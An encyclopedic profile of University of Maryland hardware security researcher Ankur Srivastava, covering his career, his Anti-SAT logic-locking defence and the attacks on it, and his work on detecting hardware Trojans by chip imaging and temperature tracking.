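# Ankur Srivastava: hardware security professor at the University of Maryland

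## Education, academic career and research group

Ankur Srivastava is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland, College Park. His field is hardware security, the study of how attackers copy chips, alter them or extract secrets from them, and how to prevent such attacks. He came to it from design automation, which involves writing software that turns a circuit description into a chip layout within limits on speed, power and heat. He comes up in debates on AI governance because some proposals for overseeing AI depend on functions inside the chips that train it, and those functions are of little use if a chip's owner can tamper with them. In 2025 he and nine others co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on that idea.

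### How a chip reaches its user

Chip designers first describe what a circuit should do in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. *Variability-Aware VLSI Design Automation for Nanoscale Technologies* (Khandelwal, 2007), a doctoral dissertation that Srivastava supervised, describes the steps that follow. Logic-synthesis software converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, using a library of ready-made cells. Physical-design software then chooses a position for every gate and a route for every wire, and the designers check along the way that signals will arrive on time. The finished layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Other firms may then package, test and distribute the chips.

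At each handover, one party has to trust another. Designers often buy blocks of circuitry, which can hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip. The foundry needs the whole layout to make the chip, so a dishonest insider there could steal the design, make extra chips to sell privately or add a Trojan. A distributor can sell used or counterfeit parts as new, and buyers have few ways to catch this because authentication of individual chips is uncommon, according to AFCEA, a defence-electronics association. With the right equipment, a user can strip the chip layer by layer to recover the design, or measure its side channels (unintended signals such as timing, power use or heat) to work out a secret key.

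Adding security to a finished chip design seldom works. A spokesperson for DARPA, the US defence research agency, called it "nearly impossible" in Breaking Defense's *DARPA Seeks Secure Microchip Supply Chain* (2020). Designers therefore have to build in protection while they are still using software to design the circuit, and trade it off against speed, power and area. Srivastava began by optimising those three, so he is familiar with such trade-offs.

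### Training and posts

Srivastava earned a B.Tech in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in 1998 and an M.S. in electrical and computer engineering from Northwestern University in 2000. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, and the department gave him its outstanding dissertation award. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Majid Sarrafzadeh advised the dissertation, *Methodologies for High Performance and Low Power Integrated Systems*. Sarrafzadeh had also moved from Northwestern to UCLA, in 2000.

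In *Timing Driven Gate Duplication*, Srivastava, Kastner and colleagues (2004) proposed speeding up circuits by copying gates that feed many others and splitting the load between the original and the copy. Such gates are slow because they have to charge the inputs of every gate they feed. In a small worked example, copying cuts the delay through the circuit from five units to four, where neither resizing gates nor inserting amplifiers would help. However, a copy adds load to the gates that drive it, so a copy that helps in one place can increase delay upstream. Finding the best set of copies is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm instead sweeps the circuit from outputs to inputs, recording each gate's best timing with and without a copy, then sweeps forward to decide which gates to copy and back again to make the copies.

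Srivastava joined Maryland as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2002. According to *Dr. Srivastava's CV*, he was promoted to associate professor in 2009 and to full professor in July 2014. He has also held a joint appointment in the university's Institute for Systems Research since 2008. He was his department's associate chair for graduate affairs from 2013 to 2018, and in January 2018 became the engineering school's first associate dean for graduate programmes, serving until a successor took over in August 2019. The dean named him the institute's seventh director for a five-year term from 1 July 2019, according to the University of Maryland's *Ankur Srivastava named seventh director of ISR* (2019).

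The institute began in 1985 as a joint centre of Maryland and Harvard, one of the first six Engineering Research Centers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the University of Maryland's *At the forefront of systems research since 1985*, its original purpose was the design and control of large, complicated engineering systems, which involves many departments. It became a permanent part of the university in 1992. More than 60 faculty members and other researchers from 13 departments now work there, on subjects that have ranged from air-traffic scheduling to the neuroscience of hearing.

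As director, Srivastava put much of his effort into semiconductors. In 2022 the university and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton set up the Mid-Atlantic Semiconductor Collaborative, led by Srivastava and the institute, to take part in the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons programme. An agreement with the Midwest Microelectronics Consortium followed in January 2024. He also oversaw new teaching programmes, including a professional master's degree in embedded systems. The University of Maryland's *Srivastava Named Inaugural Director of Semiconductor Initiatives and Innovation* credits him with a part in more than $31 million of awards connected with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chipmaking. That sum matches the first-year funding that the university's *UMD, Partners Receive $31M for Semiconductor Research* reports for all five projects in one round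 of the Midwest consortium's awards, so it does not indicate his own laboratory's income. His group shares only one of the five projects, working with Northrop Grumman, NVIDIA and others to build security measures into future graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation.

He left the directorship on 1 January 2025 to become the university's first director of semiconductor initiatives and innovation. In that role he led a day-long retreat in November 2025 for nearly 100 Maryland researchers from engineering, physics, materials science and computer science.

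### From timing to heat to security

Srivastava's early papers at Maryland deal with variation in chip manufacturing. No two transistors come out of a foundry exactly alike, and the differences matter more as transistors shrink. Two chips with the same layout can run at noticeably different speeds; Khandelwal cites a spread of as much as 30% in high-performance designs. Manufacturers sort the chips into speed bins and sell the slow ones cheaply or throw them away.

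In 2007 Srivastava and Vishal Khandelwal, then his doctoral student, won the best paper award at the International Symposium on Physical Design for a way to reduce that loss. Their method combines two techniques that engineers had applied separately. In the older one, gate sizing, designers choose the size of each gate before manufacture. A larger gate switches faster but takes up more area and adds load to the gates that drive it. In the other, designers add adjustable delays, called tunable buffers, to the network that distributes the clock signal, and the manufacturer sets them for each chip after fabrication.

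Adjusting the clock helps because of how a chip keeps time. Data moves between storage elements known as flip-flops, which capture their inputs at each tick. If the clock reaches flip-flop *i* at time T*i* and flip-flop *j* at time T*j*, the slowest path between them takes D*ij*, the clock period is T*clk*, and *j* needs its input to be steady for a time S*j* before the tick, then the chip works only if

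T*i* + D*ij* ≤ T*clk* + T*j* − S*j*.

If the path turns out slower than planned, delaying the clock at *j* raises T*j* and restores the inequality. But data then leaves *j* later, so the next path has that much less time. Since one buffer usually serves many flip-flops, fixing one path can also break another. Wide tuning ranges also use more area and power.

Khandelwal and Srivastava treated the choice as an optimisation in two stages. Before manufacture, the designer picks every gate's size and every buffer's range; after it, the manufacturer picks the settings that suit each chip. The aim is to minimise the cost of the tuning hardware together with what they call binning yield loss, the average penalty for missing the target speed:

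binning yield loss = ∫ q(t − T*cons*) p(t) dt, taken over delays t longer than the target T*cons*,

where p(t) is the probability density of a chip having delay t, and q is a penalty that rises with the size of the miss. They proved that the problem is convex so long as it covers only signals that might arrive too late. A convex problem has no false summits, so a standard method finds the true optimum. Signals that arrive too early spoil the convexity, and for those they fell back on a heuristic.

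They compared three approaches on benchmark circuits. Sizing the gates without regard to variation and then adding tunable buffers by an earlier method left an average of 22% of chips too slow. Resizing the gates to account for variation, without changing the buffers, reduced this to 19%. Choosing gate sizes and buffer tuning ranges together reduced it to 3%. Khandelwal and Srivastava (2008) reported 23%, 15% and 4% in the journal version, *Variability-Driven Formulation for Simultaneous Gate Sizing and Postsilicon Tunability Allocation*. The fairer comparison is between the second and third figures in each set, because both methods account for variation and differ in whether they make the two decisions together. These results all come from simulation, and the method takes the buffer positions as given. Srivastava described the goal as an "optimal balancing point" between work done before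 and after manufacture in the University of Maryland's *Srivastava, Khandelwal Win Award for Computer Engineering Research* (2007).

From about 2008 his group turned to heat, working on ways to estimate the temperature across a chip from a few noisy sensors and to schedule work so that processors and data centres stay cool. By 2011 it had moved on to chips made of several stacked layers of circuitry. Stacking shortens the wires between layers but traps heat in the middle, where a heat sink on the surface cannot easily draw it out. Liquid pumped through microscopic channels in the stack can remove this heat, but the channels take up silicon that is also needed for the vertical wires joining the layers, so the cooling and wiring have to be planned together. Srivastava, his student Bing Shi and the thermal engineer Avram Bar-Cohen won a best paper award in 2012 for a hybrid design that combines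 liquid channels with vertical metal columns that carry heat. A $925,000 NSF grant, which he led jointly with Georgia Tech, funded more work on cooling.

Srivastava began publishing regularly on security in 2012, after one earlier paper, written with Lin Yuan and Gang Qu in 2005, on protecting chip-design software against theft. The new work grew out of his earlier research. The first papers concern physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive an identity from random manufacturing variation, which he had spent ten years trying to suppress. In 2013 he and his students proposed using temperature readings to detect hardware Trojans. He also continued working in his earlier field. In 2016, when he and Yang Xie published their Anti-SAT defence for logic locking, most of his conference papers were still about stacked chips and their cooling.

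### Students and collaborators

The group's doctoral graduates follow the same path. The posts below come from Srivastava's CV of about 2017, except Forte's, which is more recent.

| Graduate | Ph.D. | Work with Srivastava | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azadeh Davoodi | 2006 | Power and timing under variation | Associate professor, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Vishal Khandelwal | 2007 | Variation and post-silicon tuning | Synopsys |
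| Domenic Forte | 2013 | Energy-aware video systems, then chip identity and Trojans | Professor, University of Florida |
| Bing Shi | 2013 | Liquid cooling of stacked chips | Oracle |
| Caleb Serafy | 2016 | Stacked processors and their cooling | Oracle |
| Tiantao Lu | 2016 | Wiring and reliability in stacked chips | Cadence |

Synopsys, Cadence and Oracle recur in the list, the first two because they are leading sellers of chip-design software. Yufu Zhang, who worked on temperature sensing, also went to Synopsys.

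Most of the later students worked on security. Chongxi Bao, who studied Trojan detection, was due to join Google in 2017. Yang Xie, who worked on logic locking, and Zhiyuan Yang, who worked on liquid cooling, expected to finish in 2018. Ankit Mondal and Abhishek Chakraborty expected to finish in 2021. According to the University of Maryland's *Srivastava, Ankur*, two students have taken academic posts in the field: Michael Zuzak accepted a tenure-track position at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Yuntao Liu is an assistant professor at Lehigh University. Liu and Srivastava still write together, and their most recent joint paper, from 2026, is about the similarity between logic locking and Trojans.

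### Defence work and honours

Much of Srivastava's defence funding is for attacking protections that other people designed. DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme aimed to have design software add security to chips with little expert help. Synopsys and Northrop Grumman each led a team building such tools, while a third team, under Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, tried to break them. The university's share was $4.96 million over four years. According to the University of Maryland's *$4.96M for Maryland researchers in DARPA AISS semiconductor security project*, Srivastava's part was to plant various Trojans in designs and measure how well the tools found them, and to test the techniques for hiding a circuit's function.

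He had a similar task in an Intel-led Defense Department project on packaging several small chips, or chiplets, as one device. He was principal investigator of a three-year, $699,895 subcontract for the project, with Gang Qu as co-investigator. The University of Maryland's *Srivastava, Qu part of Department of Defense 'SHIP' Project hardware security team* lists the attacks he was to try, which included searching for the secret keys of locked circuits and removing the locking circuitry. He also led a team that tested the security of another line of Intel chips. He assessed a locking method based on signal delays for an Air Force project under Northrop Grumman, which has also funded his research directly.

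Srivastava returns to his first subject, power, in a newer DARPA project. The $1.8 million project began in June 2026 and aims to let designers of AI systems directly measure and optimise energy use in joules. Cunxi Yu leads it, and Srivastava is one of three co-principal investigators, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD ECE Team Launches $1.8M DARPA Project to Make AI Energy-Aware* (2026).

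Srivastava received his department's George Corcoran teaching award for 2007–2008 and the institute's outstanding faculty award in 2014. In November 2022 the university announced that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in his field, had made him a Fellow in its class of 2023. The citation, "for contributions to chip hardware security", does not mention the timing and cooling research that makes up most of his CV. According to the University of Maryland's *Ankur Srivastava elected IEEE Fellow*, he had recently become an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Computers*, responsible for security and privacy. At the IEEE's symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST), he joined the programme committee in 2014, managed the finances in 2016 and served as co-general chair in 2024.

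## Logic locking and the Anti-SAT defence

Logic locking is meant to stop a foundry from selling unauthorised copies of the chips it makes. The designer adds key inputs to the circuit so that it works correctly only with the right secret key. The designer then sends the locked layout to the foundry and, after manufacture, loads the key into tamper-proof memory on each legitimate chip. Any extra chips the foundry makes lack the key and produce wrong outputs. In 2015 researchers published the SAT attack, a general method for working out these keys. Srivastava and his student Yang Xie designed Anti-SAT to block it.

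### Locking a small circuit

Consider a circuit with one gate, y = a AND b, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. To lock it, the designer passes the output through an XOR gate whose other input is a key bit, k. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so the locked circuit computes

y = (a AND b) ⊕ k.

The gate passes the answer through unchanged when k = 0 and inverts it when k = 1, making every answer wrong. If designers used only XOR gates, an attacker could read the key off the layout, since every bit would be 0. Designers therefore mix in XNOR gates, for which the right bit is 1, and add inverters so that an attacker cannot infer the key from the gate types.

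All chips made from one layout share the same key, so a dishonest customer who learned it could pass it to the foundry. *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field that Srivastava co-wrote, describes a way to prevent this. Each chip generates its own pair of encryption keys when it first powers up, and the designer sends the shared key in a form that only that chip can decrypt.

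Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the locked netlist, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout, and a working chip with the key loaded, bought on the open market. They also assume that shields and sensors keep the attacker from reading the key directly out of the chip's memory.

### The SAT attack

A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, used one to attack locked circuits. The attack works as follows:

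1. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs. At least one of those keys must be wrong.
2. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The attacker adds the result to the formula, which rules out every key that gives any other output for that input.
4. The solver looks for another such input among the remaining keys, and the process repeats until it proves that none exists. Any remaining key then unlocks the circuit.

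Chakraborty and colleagues work through a circuit with three key bits, and so eight possible keys. The first input rules out four wrong keys, the second rules out two more, and the third rules out the last one.

Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on six published locking schemes and unlocked 418 of 441 circuits. Longer keys helped little. Designers had tried to make wrong keys cause as many errors as possible, but such keys are easy to rule out.

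### The Anti-SAT block

Anti-SAT is a small circuit that limits how many wrong keys each round of an attack can rule out. Xie and Srivastava presented it in 2016 at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. *Anti-SAT* (Xie and Srivastava, 2019), published in an IEEE journal, gives a longer account.

The block takes n signals from the original circuit, written together as X, and 2n key bits in two halves, K₁ and K₂. It contains a function g and the exact opposite of g, and it computes

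Y = g(X ⊕ K₁) AND NOT g(X ⊕ K₂),

where ⊕ applies XOR bit by bit. An XOR gate then joins Y to a wire in the original circuit. When Y is 0 the wire keeps its value, and when Y is 1 the wire flips and causes an error.

If the two halves of the key match, g and its opposite receive the same value, so one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Y is then always 0 and the circuit works. If the halves differ, Y is 1 for some inputs. For example, if g is a two-input AND gate, K₁ = 00 and K₂ = 01, then for X = 11, g receives 11 and its opposite receives 10. Both output 1, so Y = 1. Y is 0 for the other three values of X.

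The minimum number of rounds comes from counting keys. There are 2²ⁿ possible keys, and the 2ⁿ whose halves match are right, which leaves 2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ wrong ones. (This assumes that unequal halves never cancel out, which is true when g is an AND gate.) Let p be the number of inputs for which g gives 1. For a given X, a round removes a wrong key only if that key makes Y equal 1. X ⊕ K₁ must then be one of the p inputs for which g gives 1, so there are p choices of K₁. X ⊕ K₂ must be one of the other 2ⁿ − p, so there are 2ⁿ − p choices of K₂. Each round therefore removes at most p(2ⁿ − p) wrong keys, and

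number of rounds ≥ (2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ) / (p(2ⁿ − p)).

Xie and Srivastava prove this bound. An AND gate with n inputs has p = 1, which simplifies the bound to 2ⁿ. With n = 4, there are 240 wrong keys and each round removes at most 15, so the attack needs 16 rounds. With n = 16, it needs 65,536. The bound is exact for p = 1 because the block has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the attack can never need more than 2ⁿ rounds.

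### Tests and overhead

Xie and Srivastava ran the SAT attack on blocks of different sizes, using a desktop processor and a limit of ten hours. With p = 1, the results were:

| Block inputs (n) | Rounds by the formula | Rounds measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 1.1 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 5.4 minutes |
| 14 | 16,384 | 16,383 | 75 minutes |
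| 16 | 65,536 | Unfinished | Over 10 hours |

Each measured figure is one less than the formula gives. Xie and Srivastava do not explain the difference, which may just come from how the attack software counts rounds. Running time grows faster than the number of rounds, probably because the solver's formula gets longer after each round.

They also tested six benchmark circuits of 546 to 6,473 gates. With conventional locking alone, the attack never took more than 67 rounds or 18 minutes, even when they added more key bits. When they combined conventional locking with a 16-input Anti-SAT block, the attack did not succeed on any of the six circuits within ten hours. A foundry that wants to steal a valuable design could run the attack for longer, but a 32-input block would force more than four billion rounds and add only about 128 gates, or about four per input.

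For n = 16 the block adds about 64 gates, or 12% of the smallest test circuit and 1% of the largest. These figures are estimates, and Xie and Srivastava did not measure the effect on power or speed. The block's position also affects how well it resists attack. When they connected a 16-input block to random wires in one circuit, instead of to its main inputs, the attack succeeded in an average of 11,461 rounds and less than three hours. Signals inside a circuit often depend on one another, so some combinations never reach the block.

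### Why a wrong key does little damage

With p = 1, a wrong key in the Anti-SAT block causes an error for only one input pattern in 2ⁿ. For n = 16, that is one in 65,536, so a pirated chip with a wrong key in the block almost always gives the correct output. Raising p causes more errors but makes the attack easier. By the same counting as before, the average wrong key in a 16-input block with p = 81 corrupts about 0.1% of patterns, and the attack on that block took 10,675 rounds. With p = 30,375, the average wrong key corrupts about 25%, and the attack took 273 rounds and three seconds.

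Xie and Srivastava acknowledged this weakness and recommended using Anti-SAT together with conventional locking. The conventional locking would make a pirated chip fail often, and the Anti-SAT block would resist the SAT attack.

### Attacks on Anti-SAT

Critics replied that an attacker does not need the right key. The original circuit remains complete beside the Anti-SAT block, so a foundry can find the block, disconnect it and fix its output at 0. This leaves at most a conventionally locked circuit, which the SAT attack can unlock.

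In September 2016, Yasin, Mazumdar and two colleagues showed in *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* how to find the block. When p = 1, g almost always gives 0 and its opposite almost always gives 1. The gate that combines them stands out because its two inputs are heavily skewed in opposite directions. Their attack worked on every variant of Anti-SAT and took less than two minutes on circuits of up to 22,000 gates. The four had independently developed a similar defence, SARLock, which an attacker can also remove.

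In the journal version, Xie and Srivastava proposed hiding the block by replacing some of its logic with lookup tables whose contents the foundry never sees, and by tangling its wires with those of the main circuit. They proved that the extra key bits would not reduce the number of SAT rounds below 2ⁿ. They conceded that hiding the block adds overhead, and they reported no removal attacks on the hidden version. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, other researchers later found a way to separate the key bits that hide the block from the block's own key bits, and then to remove the block.

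A bypass attack leaves the Anti-SAT block in place. The attacker loads any wrong key, finds the few inputs that produce wrong outputs, and adds a small circuit to correct those outputs. With p = 1, there is only one such input. Domenic Forte, one of Srivastava's former students, helped develop this attack.

Combining Anti-SAT with conventional locking did not solve the problem either. Approximate versions of the SAT attack stop early and return a key that is right for nearly all inputs, usually after solving the conventional part and leaving only the rare errors. In *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, Shen, Rezaei and Zhou instead flip key bits to work out which part of the lock each belongs to, then attack the parts separately.

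Yasin, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and others responded to removal attacks with stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL). This method changes the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for chosen inputs, and adds a unit that corrects them when it has the right key. An attacker who removes the unit is left with a faulty circuit. But the altered circuit can contain traces of the key. In *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018), Sirone and Subramanyan searched for these traces and defeated 65 of 80 circuits locked with one version of SFLL. For 58 of those, their analysis left a single candidate key, so a foundry would not have needed a working chip to find it.

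### Strong Anti-SAT

Srivastava's group then looked for a lock whose wrong keys do more damage. *Strong Anti-SAT*, a 2020 conference paper, presented one, and *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) described it more fully. Yuntao Liu, Michael Zuzak, Xie, Abhishek Chakraborty and Srivastava, all of Maryland, wrote both papers.

In the 2021 paper, they argue that every locking scheme faces the same trade-off. Their argument uses a table with a row for each input and a column for each wrong key, where a cell is marked if the key gives a wrong output for that input. The share of marked cells, γ, is both the average share of inputs that a wrong key corrupts and the average share of wrong keys that an input exposes. If each round of the attack removes at most a share γ of the wrong keys on average, the attack needs at least 1/γ rounds on average.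 For Anti-SAT, 1/γ equals the bound that Xie and Srivastava had already found.

This result guarantees that a lock with few errors takes many rounds to break, but it does not prove that a lock with many errors breaks quickly. For the block with p = 30,375, the formula guarantees a minimum of only five rounds, but the attack took 273.

Strong Anti-SAT keeps γ low but concentrates the errors on inputs that matter to the software. The designer chooses m critical inputs, such as numbers that a processor often multiplies. An extra function in front of g divides the possible values of K₁ into m equal groups and assigns one group to each critical input. Every wrong key then causes an error on at least one critical input, while only one wrong key in 2ⁿ affects any given non-critical input.

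The solver has to try all m critical inputs. It tries an ordinary input only if it reaches it before the critical input that exposes the same wrong keys. If it picks inputs at random, this happens half the time, so the expected number of rounds is

m + (2ⁿ − m)/2 = (2ⁿ + m)/2.

With n = 14 and m = 4, this gives 8,194 rounds, about half of what the original Anti-SAT block would require. Adding blocks recovers much of the loss; four would raise the figure to 13,108.

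Liu and colleagues tested the idea by locking the multiplier in a simulated 32-bit processor. They ran nine general-purpose programs and five image-recognition tasks, which can tolerate many small errors. SFLL visibly reduced accuracy on the most tolerant tasks only when the lock was weak enough for the solver to break in about 1,000 rounds, or a few minutes. Strong Anti-SAT disrupted the software about as much as SFLL with the same critical inputs, and it took more rounds to break when there was more than one such input. On average, it needed 1.9% more area than SFLL and added 0.9% more delay.

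An attacker could still remove the Strong Anti-SAT block, so the 2021 paper also includes a version called Robust SAS. As in SFLL, the main circuit gives wrong answers for the critical inputs and the added block corrects them, so removing the block leaves errors where they do the most harm. The experiments measured SAT rounds, software errors and overhead, but did not look for structural traces like those that exposed SFLL. The design also relies on the attacker not learning which inputs are critical. Liu and colleagues note that someone could find them through the chip's test circuitry, which they expect designers to disable or protect.

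### Can logic locking be secure?

Srivastava's co-authors on *Keynote*, which appeared in print in October 2020, included Yasin, Rajendran and Sinanoglu, who had broken Anti-SAT. The paper's nine authors, listed alphabetically, came from Maryland, Texas A&M University and New York University Abu Dhabi. In its table of attacks and defences, Anti-SAT resists the original SAT attack but is vulnerable to four of the five removal attacks. The table lists the bypass attack as a removal attack.

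They describe logic locking as "still in its infancy" and criticise the habit of designing each defence against one particular attack. A scheme with a sound mathematical proof can still fail because of how designers build it into a circuit. Some schemes in the table had no known successful attack but had other problems. One based on hard-to-reverse functions made circuits 10 to 20 times larger or slower, and a newer form of SFLL protected only a handful of inputs. The nine researchers recommend clearer definitions of security, borrowed from research on hiding how software works, and design tools that do not leave traces of the lock.

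To test locks more fairly, Tan, Karri and colleagues organised an exercise in which some teams locked circuits and others tried to break them. Srivastava and Zuzak were among the attackers. The organisers concluded in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) that researchers' usual ways of evaluating locks had serious gaps.

The best argument for continuing is that the alternatives protect against fewer untrusted parties. In a comparison of five techniques, Chakraborty and colleagues found that only locking could protect a design from every untrusted party they considered, from suppliers of circuit blocks to the final user. The SAT attack also needs a working chip, which may be hard to get if the designer never sells the chips openly. But according to the survey, most practical uses do not offer that protection, and Sirone and Subramanyan's attack often works without a chip.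 Companies have shown some interest too. Liu and colleagues report that a processor with logic locking is already on sale.

Zhong and Guin (2022) write in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* that SAT-based attacks have made most locking schemes ineffective. Anti-SAT and its successors resisted the original attack, but researchers then found other ways to break them. A proof that the solver needs many rounds does not help if the foundry can recover the design without finding the key.

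*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) sets the stricter goal that someone without the key should learn nothing about the original circuit. The basic form of Anti-SAT cannot meet this goal because the foundry receives the whole original circuit with the block attached. To meet it, defenders would need to hide the design as well as the key.

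## Trojan detection, chip identity and the protection of neural networks

Besides copying a chip, a dishonest foundry could add a hardware Trojan to it. A typical Trojan has a trigger, activated by a rare event such as a particular input, and a payload, which then leaks a secret or disables part of the chip. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves almost normally, so ordinary testing seldom finds the Trojan. Between 2013 and 2016, Srivastava, Domenic Forte and Chongxi Bao published two ways of looking for Trojans, one based on images of sample chips and the other on a chip's temperature while it runs. The group also worked on circuits that give each chip an identity, and later studied neural network tampering and theft.

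### Finding Trojans in images

Engineers can check what a foundry has made by opening the chip's package, stripping the chip one layer at a time and photographing each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Normally they then label every wire and transistor and rebuild the netlist, which is slow and needs experienced analysts. In *On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2014) proposed skipping those last steps and comparing the images directly with the layout the designer sent to the foundry.

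A real chip never matches its layout exactly, because manufacturing distorts the shapes and stripping the layers adds more damage. The software has to tell this noise from a deliberate change:

1. It divides the image of each layer into squares 800 nanometres wide.
2. It describes each square by five numbers. Three compare areas. For example, if Y is the shape in the photograph and Z*in* is the designed shape shrunk by a margin for noise, the first number is area(Y ∩ Z*in*) / area(Z*in*), which drops below 1 when material is missing. Two more look for extra material, and the last two measure how far the centre of the shape has moved.
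3. A one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from examples of one kind only, draws a boundary around the values that most squares have. It needs no examples of Trojans. Bao and his co-authors assume that a Trojan takes up a small part of the chip, so nearly all squares are normal.
4. Squares outside the boundary are suspicious. The software reports a Trojan only if at least two of them are neighbours, since isolated ones are probably noise.

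They tested the method on six circuits of 57 to 122,559 gates. For each circuit they made one version with an added component, one with a missing component and one with a gate of double width, then generated ten noisy copies of every version. The classifier flagged all the altered chips and none of the clean ones. One chip was enough for training on the four larger circuits. Training took about three and a half hours for the largest circuit.

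These results come from simulated images, with the settings that had worked best in earlier trials. They are most sensitive to ν, the largest share of training squares that the classifier may leave outside its boundary. On a circuit of 283 gates, ν = 0.007 gave perfect results. With ν = 0.0005, the classifier caught 9% of the chips with additions, 6% of those with deletions and none of those with a widened gate. With ν = 0.02 it raised a false alarm on 46% of clean chips, and with ν = 0.05 on all of them. Bao and colleagues suggest choosing ν so that 10 to 15 squares per layer fall outside the boundary.

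In a 2016 journal article, *On Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, Bao, Forte and Srivastava replaced the classifier with K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups by similarity. They again reported high accuracy in simulation and compared the two methods.

Neither version can check the chips that a customer will use, because the inspection destroys them. The 2014 paper therefore recommends inspection for confirming that a few sample chips are free of Trojans, so that other tests can use measurements from such chips as a reference. A foundry that put a Trojan into only some of its chips might still escape detection.

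### Detecting Trojans by temperature

A Trojan that goes unnoticed during testing may be detectable once it activates. Forte, Bao and Srivastava (2013), in *Temperature Tracking*, simulated a communications chip with a Trojan that blocks transmission. The chip's power consumption differed from that of a clean chip by only 3% while the Trojan was dormant, but fell by 40% once it was active. Measuring power throughout a chip takes extra circuitry, but power turns into heat, and many processors already have temperature sensors to prevent overheating.

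Their method divides the chip into 320 regions and predicts the temperature of each from

T[k] = A·T[k−1] + B·P[k−1],

where T[k] lists the temperatures at time step k, P lists the power used in each region, and A and B describe how heat spreads and how power warms the chip. A Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, makes a prediction using the power that the clean design should consume. It then compares the prediction with the sensor readings and corrects its estimate.

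Small prediction errors are normal. If they come only from noise, the error at one step doesn't help predict the next, and the product of successive errors averages close to zero. An active Trojan changes the real power consumption, so the predictions keep missing in the same direction and the average product grows. The system raises an alarm when the average over 50 steps stays beyond a threshold for more than ten steps in a row.

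Forte and his co-authors ran 100 trials with the Trojan active and 100 with it dormant for each of five public test circuits. With 16 sensors, the Kalman filter gave these results:

| What the Trojan does | Change in power | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a serial port transmitting | −40% | 100% | 0% |
| Leaks an internal signal | +54% | 100% | 0% |
| Turns off encryption | −28% | 100% | 0% |
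| Blocks messages to a processor | −1.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Disables a processor's jump instructions | −72% | 100% | 0% |

The method did no better than guessing on the fourth Trojan, because the change in power was too small, but it found the others within 32 milliseconds on average. A simpler version, in which each sensor checks its own reading and the majority decides, found the same four Trojans but took up to 210 milliseconds. It also raised false alarms in 45% to 79% of trials on those four circuits when it used four sensors, but none when it used 16.

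The experiments did not account for manufacturing variation. Forte and colleagues proposed correcting for it by calibrating each chip after manufacture, but did not simulate the calibration. They also acknowledged that a Trojan active for only a few clock cycles might not warm the chip noticeably, and recommended temperature tracking as a supplement to factory tests. Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2015) developed the approach further in a journal article.

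### Where Trojan detection stands

Other researchers have since tried image inspection on real chips. In a 2023 study by Puschner and colleagues, one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips and another looked for them in microscope images. According to the trade publication Electronics For You, the second team found every change in the chips with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre features, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. It missed changes only in the 28-nanometre chip, which uses technology more than a decade old.

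A better microscope may not fix this, because some cells that do opposite things look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found such pairs when they re-examined the same images. One pair is a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In a 28-nanometre processor design, swapping two such cells made the processor treat all software as fully privileged. Designers can protect against this by avoiding cells that have a lookalike.

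The group's two methods also assume that the original design is clean. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a white paper that Srivastava co-wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes that assumption look less safe. It rates the danger of Trojan insertion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that designer, integrator and manufacturer all conspire. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. A designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware that an inspector might notice. The scale only ranks severity and rests on the four co-authors' judgement. They also call the testing stage critical, since a compromised tester could let infected chips through.

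Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford study, and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do most harm. Srivastava's early papers fit that conclusion fairly well, because imaging can find small changes but destroys the chip, while temperature tracking works on chips in use but misses Trojans that barely affect power.

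### Giving each chip an identity

Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) tell chips apart using the same manufacturing variation that complicates Trojan detection. In one common delay-based design, the chip contains pairs of identically designed loops, each with a signal circulating around it. Tiny manufacturing differences make one loop in each pair slightly faster, and the chip records a 1 or a 0 depending on which loop is faster. With 128 independent pairs, the chip has a 128-bit identity that the foundry cannot deliberately reproduce in another chip. The manufacturer can record the bits before sale and check them later to catch counterfeits.

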